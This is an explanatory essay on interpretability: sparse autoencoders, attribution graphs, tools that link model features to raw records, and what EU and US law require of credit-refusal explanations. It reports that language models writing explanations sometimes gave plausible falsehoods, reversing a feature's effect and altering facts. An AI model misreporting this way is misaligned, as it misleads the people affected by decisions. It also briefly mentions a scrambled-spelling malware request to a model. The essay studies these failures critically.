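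A more stable dictionary can explain less of the variance. An older type of SAE, which penalises total activity instead of fixing the number of active features, produced almost no unstable features. At a similar level of sparsity, it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. As with repeated SHAP runs, agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that they are right.

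### What a label predicts

Software usually labels a feature by showing another language model passages that activate it and asking what they have in common. Paulo and Belrose tested such labels by measuring how well each label separated 100 passages that activated its feature from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

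Features that reappeared in more runs had better labels on average, but some features that appeared in only one of the two dictionaries also had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The other dictionary had no close counterpart, so someone who used only that dictionary would have missed a feature that is easy to describe.

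A high score doesn't show that the model has learned the concept in the label. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few features were stable, yet labels could still score highly. A likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which words are in the text, so a feature can track a word without being part of any useful calculation.

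Researchers can test labels for arithmetic features unusually strictly because they can try every input. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, they found many mistakes in labels they had inferred from examples. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Their label fits 6 + 9 but also covers 7 + 8, which doesn't activate the feature. The researchers also wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve, so a label such as "say 'during'" would be too broad for any single feature.

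A better way to label a feature is to treat its activity as the output and attribute that activity to the raw input. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) does this for image models, where a feature may be active at one spot because of something elsewhere in the image. Its explanations often differed from those based on where the feature was most active.

Knowing what activates a feature is not enough to predict how the feature affects the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which strengthening a feature had different effects in different contexts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, discuss a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with SAE features scored 42.3,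 while steering with a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5. The two methods acted on different layers, so the use of SAE features may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a prediction through a model's features, with arrows showing how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the predicted token. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs from their transcoders, and for each prompt they add the exact residual at every layer and token as an "error node". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected model then gives the same output as the original, but only for that prompt. This agreement is not evidence for the features, because the error nodes guarantee it whatever the features are.

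Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. In one representative graph, about 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, a share Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score. The other 39 per cent started at error nodes. Their completeness score, which gives partial credit by looking at each node's direct inputs separately, was 80 per cent. The replacement score is lower because losses multiply along a path. Losing a fifth at each of two steps, for example, leaves 64 per cent. With ordinary transcoders, which make paths longer, completeness was almost the same at 78 per cent, but the replacement score fell to 37 per cent. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 80 per cent and completeness of 95 per cent for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

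In some cases the graph explains almost nothing, which an average doesn't show. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues asked it for malware using scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

An earlier method, sparse feature circuits, uses SAEs and also keeps error nodes. Its users measure faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the chosen circuit is set to its average. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits the method's inventors interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, and removing the error nodes for the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model.

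A preliminary replication, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, studied how the model Gemma 2 2B chooses between "go" and "goes" after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83. But the faithfulness formula gives extreme values when the model barely favors either verb, and the average fell to 0.53 after the researchers removed those prompts. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

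A graph can be wrong even when the transcoder behind it makes no errors. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers built a tiny network that checks in its first layer whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and in its second layer whether both are true. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output perfectly but used no second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. The graph therefore left out a step the real network needs. The training penalty encourages such shortcuts, since letting an active feature write to one more layer adds less to the penalty than activating another feature. The researchers found signs of the same tendency in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but nobody knows the true steps in those models, so this evidence is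 indirect.

### Editing with an incomplete dictionary

Researchers who use these dictionaries can reply that changing a model's behaviour correctly doesn't require a complete description of it. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the formula for an edit that leaves the residual alone:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

D contains the feature directions, and z′ is the new list of feature strengths. To switch off a feature with a strength of 4, the software subtracts 4 times its direction from the activation. The residual stays in place, as it does in the signal explanations that hold phase fixed. This test measures the effect of the edit without the damage that replacing h with its reconstruction would cause.

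Some similar edits have worked as predicted. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* used attribution graphs to find features linked to reasoning errors, and changing individual transcoder features corrected the model's faulty reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in their graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted well which effects would be large, despite the error nodes. Predictions of the exact effects were reasonably close one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

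A successful edit supports a claim about what the edit does, but the unedited model may work differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample, which a two-number activation can illustrate. Suppose the first number is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, and nothing later in the model uses it. The model's output equals the second number, which is always 0 in normal use. An analyst studies the direction (1, 1), which tracks sentiment perfectly because the second number never varies. To make a negative sentence look more positive along this direction, the analyst adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gets (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, which seems to show that the model uses sentiment, but changing only the first number from −1 to 1 would have left the output at 0.

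## Connecting features to the records behind them

Features that people design can be as hard to read as learned features, which need labels because nobody designed them. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse using a model that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. Developers had built the model's more than 400 features by hand and given them English names. When the screeners saw how much each feature contributed to a score, most of their confusion and distrust came from the features themselves, not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature appeared as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the predicted risk because two parents had no date of birth on file, and one screener couldn't see how that would protect a child.

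In other projects the feature names were clear, but readers still needed the raw data. Security analysts used a model to find infected computers, which try to contact an attacker through a stream of automatically generated web addresses. The features included the number of failed address lookups and how random the addresses looked. To decide whether an alarm was real, the analysts had to investigate the addresses themselves, which were only in the logs. Doctors who used a model to predict complications after heart surgery wanted to see the heart-rate trace, not just its mean. Zewe (2022) reports in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* that the doctors didn't understand how the software computed features such as the heart-rate trend, and wanted to look for anomalies in the original values.

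Raw data are not always better, though. Zewe describes learning scientists who preferred a combined feature called "participation" to separate counts such as the number of forum posts. The child-welfare screeners had too many numbers to read, and a single total of earlier referrals could replace separate counts for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. They also relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager. These groups are bins based on child development, unlike equal-width bins, whose edges have no meaning outside the data set. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could misuse such groupings, for example by hiding the effect of race inside a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

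### Readable, understandable, trackable, simulatable

Zytek and colleagues turned these experiences into a list of feature properties. A feature is readable if readers know the words in its name, so "age" is readable but "x12" is not. It is understandable if it refers to a real-world quantity readers can reason about. The logarithm of humidity is readable, but may not be understandable.

A feature is trackable if people can match its value to the data it came from, and simulatable if they also know enough to recompute it. Every simulatable feature is therefore trackable, but some trackable features aren't simulatable. "Test grade over time" is trackable because it comes from a student's grades, but its name doesn't give the formula. It could be the slope of a line through the grades, or the latest grade minus the average. For a student with grades of 50, 70, 90 and 70, the slope is 8 points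 per test and the difference is 0. A teacher who assumed the wrong formula could think that the student was improving when the feature recorded no change, or that nothing had changed when the feature recorded an improvement.

Some values have no raw measurement behind them, because software often fills gaps in a sensor's record with estimates. Satellite engineers in one project were confused by a chart that did not distinguish these estimates from real measurements. Zytek and colleagues count a warning about such estimates as a form of trackability.

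Data lineage is a record of the raw data and processing steps behind each value. If the software stores this record with a feature, the feature is trackable, and a program can recompute it even if the reader doesn't know the formula. But lineage doesn't measure how much each record affected the value. The lineage of a slope fitted to five monthly balances includes all five, although the middle one has a weight of zero. And if a feature is the average default rate of past borrowers in the applicant's occupation, its lineage consists mostly of other people's records, which the lender can't show the applicant.

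Even a simulatable feature explains only part of a decision. An applicant who can recompute her debt-to-income ratio still can't tell how a smaller debt would change her estimated risk, because she doesn't have the model.

### Translating explanations with Pyreal

The simplest way to explain a model in features readers understand is to train it on those features. Alexandra Zytek told Zewe that when her team retrained the child-welfare model using only interpretable features, the loss in performance was "almost negligible". She gave no figure, and the result from one project may not hold for other models. When a model needs less readable features, developers can train it on those and translate its explanations afterwards.

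*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents open-source software for connecting features to the records behind them. Its example is an estate agent using a model of Californian house prices. A standard SHAP chart shows her a latitude, a longitude, a column called "ocean_prox_nearbay" and a median income of 1.23. Pyreal's version shows a block near the bay in San Bruno with a median income of $34,231.

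The developer lists every transformation and marks whether it is for the model, the explanation algorithm or the reader. For instance, one-hot encoding is for the model, and converting coordinates into a neighbourhood name is for the reader. Pyreal then puts the data into the form the explanation algorithm requires and runs the algorithm. Next, it converts the explanation by reversing the transformations that made the data harder to read and then applying those meant for the reader. The table lists Pyreal's rules for attributions. It also gives the conditions, based on the results in earlier sections, under which the converted attribution is correct for the original variable.

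| Transformation of the data | Pyreal's rule for the attribution | When the result is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standardizing a number | Keep it | If the baseline has the same scaling |
| Sorting a number into bins | Give the bin's attribution to the number | With marginal filling |
| Merging categories | Give the merged category's attribution to the original one | With marginal filling |
| Leaving out a variable | Set it to 0 | With marginal filling |
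| One-hot encoding | Add up the columns' attributions | If the category doesn't interact with other variables |
| Combining several variables | Often no reverse exists, so Pyreal stops | – |

The last row covers the debt-to-income ratio. When Pyreal can't reverse a step, it leaves the explanation in terms of the combined feature, which is better than an arbitrary split. Explaining the whole pipeline would avoid both this problem and the one with one-hot columns, but the developer has to choose that option, because by default the explanation algorithm gets the same columns as the model.

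Transforming features for the reader can introduce new errors. The example adds the attributions for latitude and longitude to get an attribution for "San Bruno". But the model used the exact coordinates, so two blocks in San Bruno can get different attributions under the same label, and the reader can't see why. One participant in the user study complained that the neighbourhood was not an "accurate location".

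For that study, Zytek and colleagues recruited 94 people online, 30 of whom had worked in real estate. Each person saw five charts about house prices and five about students' results. One set was shown as Pyreal displays it, and the other used the model's own features. Participants rated each chart's usefulness from 1 to 5. The 28 people with little experience of either data analysis or real estate gave Pyreal's charts an average of 3.06 and the others 2.40. People with more data experience gave the charts using the model's features a higher average, 3.01 compared with 2.73 for Pyreal's. The real-estate workers, whose ratings counted only for the house-price charts, gave the two kinds similar averages of 2.88 and 2.72.

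In a follow-up, 20 new participants saw both versions of each chart side by side. Those with little machine-learning experience chose Pyreal's version in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the rest chose it in 61 of 80. The more experienced group's preference conflicts with the ratings in the first study. Perhaps people see the advantage of plain labels only when they can compare both versions, but the groups were small and made up of different people.

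All of these numbers measure opinions. Nobody in the study had to make a decision or predict what the model would do, and a chart with clear labels could get a high rating even if its attributions were wrong. Zytek and colleagues leave a formal check of the converted explanations' fidelity to future work. The written comments are better evidence that the labels helped people think about the model. In seven comments on Pyreal's charts, participants questioned the model's logic, for example by objecting that income had too much influence on the price. They did so in only one comment on the other charts. Most comments on those charts were about what the features meant, and one participant asked what −0.58 bedrooms could be.

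### How VBridge finds the records behind a feature

Pyreal changes how a chart names and groups its variables, but a doctor looking at a patient's mean heart rate needs to know which minutes of the operation made it abnormal. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for this, built with six clinicians at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. The tool explains models that predict five types of complication after heart surgery. The data covered 1,826 children, 456 of whom had complications.

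VBridge works as follows:

1. An algorithm called Deep Feature Synthesis builds the features. It follows the links between the hospital's tables, for example from an operation to the pulse readings taken during it, and then applies a function such as the mean, the standard deviation or the slope. VBridge stores this path for every feature.
2. SHAP attributes the prediction to the features, and the clinician picks one to investigate.
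3. VBridge takes a short window of readings and replaces them with points on a straight line, which removes any dip or spike.
4. It recomputes the feature. If the value changes from z to z′, every reading in the window gets a score of (z − z′)/|z|. The window then moves along and the process repeats, with each reading's scores added together.
5. VBridge chooses a threshold to separate the most influential readings from the rest.
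6. It highlights the periods above the threshold on the patient's chart, keeping those that push the feature away from its average among similar patients.

The threshold in step 5 is the mean of the scores, μ, plus some multiple of their standard deviation, σ. VBridge tries several multiples and keeps the one that maximises

(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (N + S²)

where N is the number of readings above the threshold, S is the number of separate periods they form, and Δμ and Δσ are the amounts by which μ and σ fall when those readings are left out. A good threshold therefore removes most of the unusual scores with few readings. Squaring S favours a few continuous periods over many scattered ones, partly because an isolated reading may be an error.

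Suppose six pulse readings are 120, 120, 60, 120, 120 and 120, with a mean of 110. If VBridge replaces the second, third and fourth readings with a straight line from the second to the fourth, all three become 120 and the mean rises to 120. The window's score is (110 − 120)/110, or about −0.09, because the dip lowered the mean by 10, which is about 9 per cent of 110.

The score depends on the type of line. A least-squares line through the same three readings is flat at 100, so their sum is still 300, the mean is still 110 and the score is 0. Replacing readings with their least-squares line never changes the mean or slope of the whole series. With that line, VBridge could find influential periods for standard deviations but not for means or trends. Cheng and colleagues describe "a linear curve fit to the points in the window", which does not specify the type of line their software uses.

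VBridge also marks values outside a reference range, which Cheng and colleagues define as the 95 per cent confidence interval of the mean among similar patients without complications. This interval measures how precisely the mean is known, not how much these patients' values vary. In one case study, the comparison group had 550 infants, and if their values were normally distributed, about 93 per cent of those values would fall outside the interval. VBridge left many values unmarked in the case studies, so the software probably uses a wider range, but a clinician would need to know what that range is.

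### Records that moved the feature but not the prediction

VBridge measures how much each period changed a feature, but it does not run the model on the altered record, so a highlighted period may have had no effect on the prediction.

For example, suppose a model's risk score is ten times the mean of ten pulse readings, minus the highest reading. A typical patient has ten readings of 100 and a score of 1,000 − 100 = 900. Another patient has nine readings of 102 and one of 152, so the mean is 107 and the score is 1,070 − 152 = 918. VBridge would highlight the spike for both features, since it raised both the mean and the maximum. But these effects cancel out in the score, which would still be 918 (1,020 − 102) if the spike had been 102 like the other readings. The 18 points above the typical score all come from the nine slightly raised readings, which VBridge would leave unmarked.

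Cheng and colleagues chose to measure the feature because an operation produces thousands of readings, and removing a few hardly changes the prediction. That is a practical difficulty, but a small change may be the correct result. Removing longer windows of readings would change the prediction more, and an analyst could recompute all the features for each window and run the model on them, as in whole-pipeline attribution.

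One of the case studies shows how easily a user can overlook the difference. A clinician was examining the record of a two-month-old baby whom the model had placed at high risk. The baby's pulse dropped suddenly at about 2:30 pm, and at 3 pm it fell to 50 beats per minute while a heart-lung machine was in use. The clinician thought the first drop was important and wanted to know whether the model had used it. VBridge mostly highlighted the later period. He wished the model had used the first drop too, but concluded that the model had relied on critical records and that its prediction was trustworthy. The highlighting could not support either conclusion, because it would have been the same for any model that used those features.

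The evaluation consisted of two case studies and two interviews, with no control group. All four clinicians were among the six who had helped design VBridge. In the second case study, a doctor with 20 years' experience read the record first and expected no complications. The explanations drew her attention to two blood measurements that she had overlooked or never used for this purpose, and she came to agree with the model's prediction. The case study doesn't include the patient's outcome, so we can't tell whether she was right to change her mind. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that people who see a prediction first may look only for evidence that supports it.

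The evidence better supports a more modest use of the records, finding errors in the data. During development, an apparent cardiac arrest turned out to come from a faulty sensor. Someone who saw only the mean pulse would have had little chance of noticing the fault.

### Better decisions or more confidence

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of a similar tool called AICare. The tool charts a patient's predicted risk over successive visits and lists the measurements that influenced the prediction. Clicking on a measurement adds its history to the chart. Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each assessed five patients with AICare and five without it. Without AICare, they had the same patient data as plain text and tables, with no predictions or interactive charts.

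The clinicians were more confident with AICare, rating their confidence 3.71 on a five-point scale compared with 3.29 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). They also found the work less demanding with AICare. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians, who gave 29 correct answers out of 40 (72.5 per cent) with AICare and 25 out of 40 (62.5 per cent) without it. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.62). The model alone was right in 80 per cent of the same ten cases.

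A study of this size could miss a real gain in accuracy, so this result doesn't prove that AICare gave people unjustified confidence. Both conditions included the records, so the study also can't isolate the effect of seeing them. But being able to check the data did expose some errors. In one case, a senior doctor noticed that the tool's written summary listed digestive disease as a risk factor for a patient whose record had a zero for it.

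A larger study found that sources can also make people accept wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin conditions. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

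The table covers the cases in which the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

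When physicians judged that a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. However, physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support in the source. No group saw the model's answers without sources, so the study can't show how much of the gain or the harm came from the sources.

These sources were medical literature, not the patient's own record, but records could plausibly have a similar effect. A doctor who checks a highlighted dip in a heart-rate trace will find it there, which can make the prediction seem well supported even if the dip did not affect the prediction. To find out whether records help, researchers would have to show two groups the same predictions and feature attributions, give only one group the linked records, and include enough wrong predictions to measure how often each group accepts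 them.

### Language models that reword attributions

Developers increasingly use language models to turn attributions into prose. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) added such a system to Pyreal. The system takes a list of features, values and SHAP attributions and writes, for example, that a house's 2,090 square feet of living space raise its predicted price by about $16,400. A second language model grades the text for accuracy, completeness and style. If the grade is too low, the software can display the original chart instead.

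People may well find prose easier to use. *NEURON* (2026) compared clinical narratives with the SHAP values behind them and scored the narratives 0.79 for how well they made sense and the raw values 0.27. The narratives also covered 94 per cent of the total SHAP attribution, though a narrative can mention a factor and still get its effect wrong.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education, using the three most important features for each. The models gave the correct direction of a feature's effect in 71.2 to 98.6 per cent of cases, and the two most expensive models did best. In 86 per cent of the errors, the models presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

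Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the data on employees, having one to five years' work experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o-mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years' experience, so the model described the most important feature's effect correctly for 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. It also changed some facts, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they had had few and suggesting that this might reflect a lack of confidence.

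Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mistakes back for correction. But this check can only make the text match the table, so if the table contains the debt-to-income ratio, an accurate text will still be about the ratio. If a language model turns "debt-to-income ratio: +8 points" into "your debts are too high", the new wording is about debt, a raw variable whose contribution nobody has calculated. The applicant's ratio may be high because her income is low, even though her debts are ordinary.

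Zhu and colleagues suggest linking every statement in a generated summary to the data behind it. The statement about the loan applicant's ratio would then link to the payments and income in the lender's file, where she could see that the payments still include the car loan she paid off last year.

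## What the law requires an explanation to refer to

Where an applicant lives partly determines whether a lender must give her the payments and income behind its reason or only the ratio. The main rules in the European Union and the United States don't distinguish raw variables from transformed features, so the answer depends on the meaning of words such as "personal data", "factors" and "specific".

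### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them (Article 15(1)(h)). The main authority on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

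The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company disclosed nothing more, so CK went to court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. There were clear signs that the information was wrong, because it implied that her credit standing was very good.

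The Vienna court asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula for the score
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value

For a pipeline, these are the raw data x, the model g, the features z and the transformation T. With all four, CK could have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation.

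The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Each person must be able to understand "which of his or her personal data have been used", even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete lineage record would presumably fail for the same reason unless the lender also summarised it.

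The words "actually applied" matter too. They would seem to rule out an explanation based on ages that the lender binned only afterwards.

The Court of Justice suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. To find that out, the lender has to run the whole pipeline on altered raw data. An attribution doesn't provide this information. An applicant who learns that her debt added 22.5 points to her risk score still doesn't know how much lower her debt would have had to be to change the result.

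CK's right to see and check the data itself comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from point (h). A loan applicant can therefore ask for the recorded payments and income even if the explanation includes only their ratio.

The explanation itself may not have to be about raw data, because the Court also held that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile that the company had generated about her. A lender could argue that a debt-to-income ratio is also personal data, so naming the ratio is enough. By that argument, even the value of a principal component might count as personal data. But the law separately requires that the applicant be able to understand the explanation, which rules out a component.

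Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. The Court ruled that a company that withholds information to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule against access that would reveal a business secret. A judge may therefore be able to check an explanation against T and g even if the applicant never sees either.

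### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

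Article 86 doesn't mention personal data or factors. A lender might claim that it covers the "main elements" by reporting that its model produced a high risk score and that the score was decisive. An applicant could reply that this explanation isn't meaningful unless it mentions her debt and income. The wording favors her over the lender, but it doesn't settle how closely the explanation must describe the raw data.

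The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR should normally take precedence when a computer alone refuses a loan. Article 86 mainly adds cases in which a loan officer decides with the help of a model. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR right.

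The starting date of Article 86 is also open to argument. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August. But the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027.

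Lenders can also cite the amended Article 111, which exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption covers every private lender's current credit model, and a lender that never redesigned its model could stay exempt indefinitely.

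Someone refused a loan in late 2026 can therefore rely more safely on the GDPR. The Commission has proposed changes to that law too, but *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an August 2026 summary by the law firm White & Case, describes them as still under negotiation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

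This points to the lender's factors, which are usually closer to z than to x. The lender has to name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how the factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

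The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and select the factors on which she fell furthest short. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses the average of applicants whose total was at or just above the passing mark. In a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall is the factor's marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed, with the comparison group as the baseline.

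Regulation B permits either baseline, and the two can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for her debt-to-income ratio and 10 for length of residence. If all applicants average 20 points on both, she falls short by 8 on the ratio and 10 on residence, so residence comes first. If those who barely passed average 19 on the ratio and 15 on residence, she falls short by 7 and 5, so the ratio comes first.

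The commentary also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. A model with interactions does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender using one would have to rely on this clause, and the commentary contains no test for which SHAP settings qualify. The two methods also do not restrict how a lender defines its factors, although binning or merging can move a factor down the list.

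Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns that a loosely accurate reason may not be enough. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believes her profession matters because of future earnings. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if the model relied on the type of shop she used.

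The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling the withdrawals "not necessarily final", though the agency won't enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The withdrawals leave the duty in place because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and the circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own.

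Regulation B changed in July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, which cover neutral policies that disadvantage a protected group, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programmes. None of them concerns the duty to give reasons. A trade magazine article, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB restated that duty for complex algorithms in a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026. This may be a mistake, because the number and content closely match those of the withdrawn 2022 circular, so a lender should confirm that the document exists before citing it.

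### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a lender's software combines the debt-to-income ratio with dozens of other variables into principal components, and rejects anyone whose third component is above a set limit. An applicant pays $2,000 a month toward her debts and earns $4,000, so her ratio is 0.5. Given her other variables, her third component is above the limit when her ratio is above 0.35. The lender compares her with someone who pays $1,000 and earns $5,000 but is otherwise identical.

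The lender could give its reason as "component 3", "debt-to-income ratio" or "debt rose from 10 to 20" (in hundreds of dollars). Each refers to a different stage of the same calculation. The table shows whether each would probably be enough to meet the legal requirements. The entries are interpretations because none of the texts deals with such a case, but the first GDPR entry follows closely from the judgment.

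| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Component 3" | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| "Debt-to-income ratio" | Probably, if she learns how the lender calculates it | Probably | Probably, if the ratio really drove the result |
| "Debt rose from 10 to 20" | Only if reworded | Only if reworded | Unclear, even if reworded |

"Component 3" doesn't tell the applicant which of her data the lender used. Regulation B requires US lenders to give specific reasons, and it rejects a bare statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Component 3" is hardly more informative, though a lender could object that it names exactly what the model scored. The example of the car's age doesn't support this objection, because an applicant knows what the age of her car is even if she doesn't see why it matters.

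If the model scored the ratio directly, a lender in the United States could easily cite it, since the official sample form includes nearly the same reason. But this model scored a component, and Regulation B doesn't let a lender tick the closest reason on the form when it isn't the factor actually used. A large loading for the ratio on component 3 wouldn't justify ticking that reason, because the loading is the same for every applicant. The lender would have to run the pipeline with this applicant's figures and show that her ratio made the difference.

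"Debt rose from 10 to 20" sounds like a statement about the applicant's past. Her payments may have been $2,000 for years, and the 10 is the figure for the person the lender compared her with. It would be better to tell her that she would have got the loan if she had paid no more than $1,400 a month, or earned at least about $5,715. The Court of Justice suggested giving this kind of information.

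It is debatable whether debt alone is a factor "actually scored" under Regulation B when it affects the score only through a ratio and a component. Leaving out income could also be a mistake, because the lender is not allowed to omit a principal reason. Debt accounts for all of the refusal when the applicant is compared with the person above, but only half when the comparison is with someone who pays $1,500 and earns $5,000. The choice of baseline could therefore determine whether the notice has to mention income.

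The same problem arises earlier in the process when a lender uses a score calculated by another company. US lenders must often disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used, but under the CFPB commentary they must still give the specific reasons for the refusal. In the EU, CK's case shows that the company that calculated the score can be required to give the explanation, even if another company refused the contract.

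### When the ratio is the better explanation

There is a good argument for letting lenders cite the debt-to-income ratio instead of the raw variables. Debt payments of $2,000 a month are a heavy burden on a monthly income of $4,000 but a light one on $20,000, so an applicant who is told only the amount of her debt learns little about why the lender was worried. The ratio expresses the burden in one familiar number. Citing it also avoids having to attribute part of the decision to debt and part to income, a split that depends on whom she is compared with. And it doesn't suggest that paying off debt is her only option, since a higher income would lower the ratio too.

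But the ratio alone won't help her find an error in the lender's file, and the CFPB noted in its 2022 circular that one purpose of the US notice requirement was to help consumers correct such errors. The lender can solve this by giving the debt and income figures along with the ratio: "Your monthly debt payments of $2,000 are 50 per cent of your monthly income of $4,000. Given the rest of your record, we could have accepted up to 35 per cent."

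All three laws allow a lender to write this, but none clearly requires all of it. In the EU, the applicant can get the two amounts by asking for her data. In the United States, the notice could give only "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason. An explanation of "component 3" could not be that short, because the lender would have to list dozens of variables and their weights.

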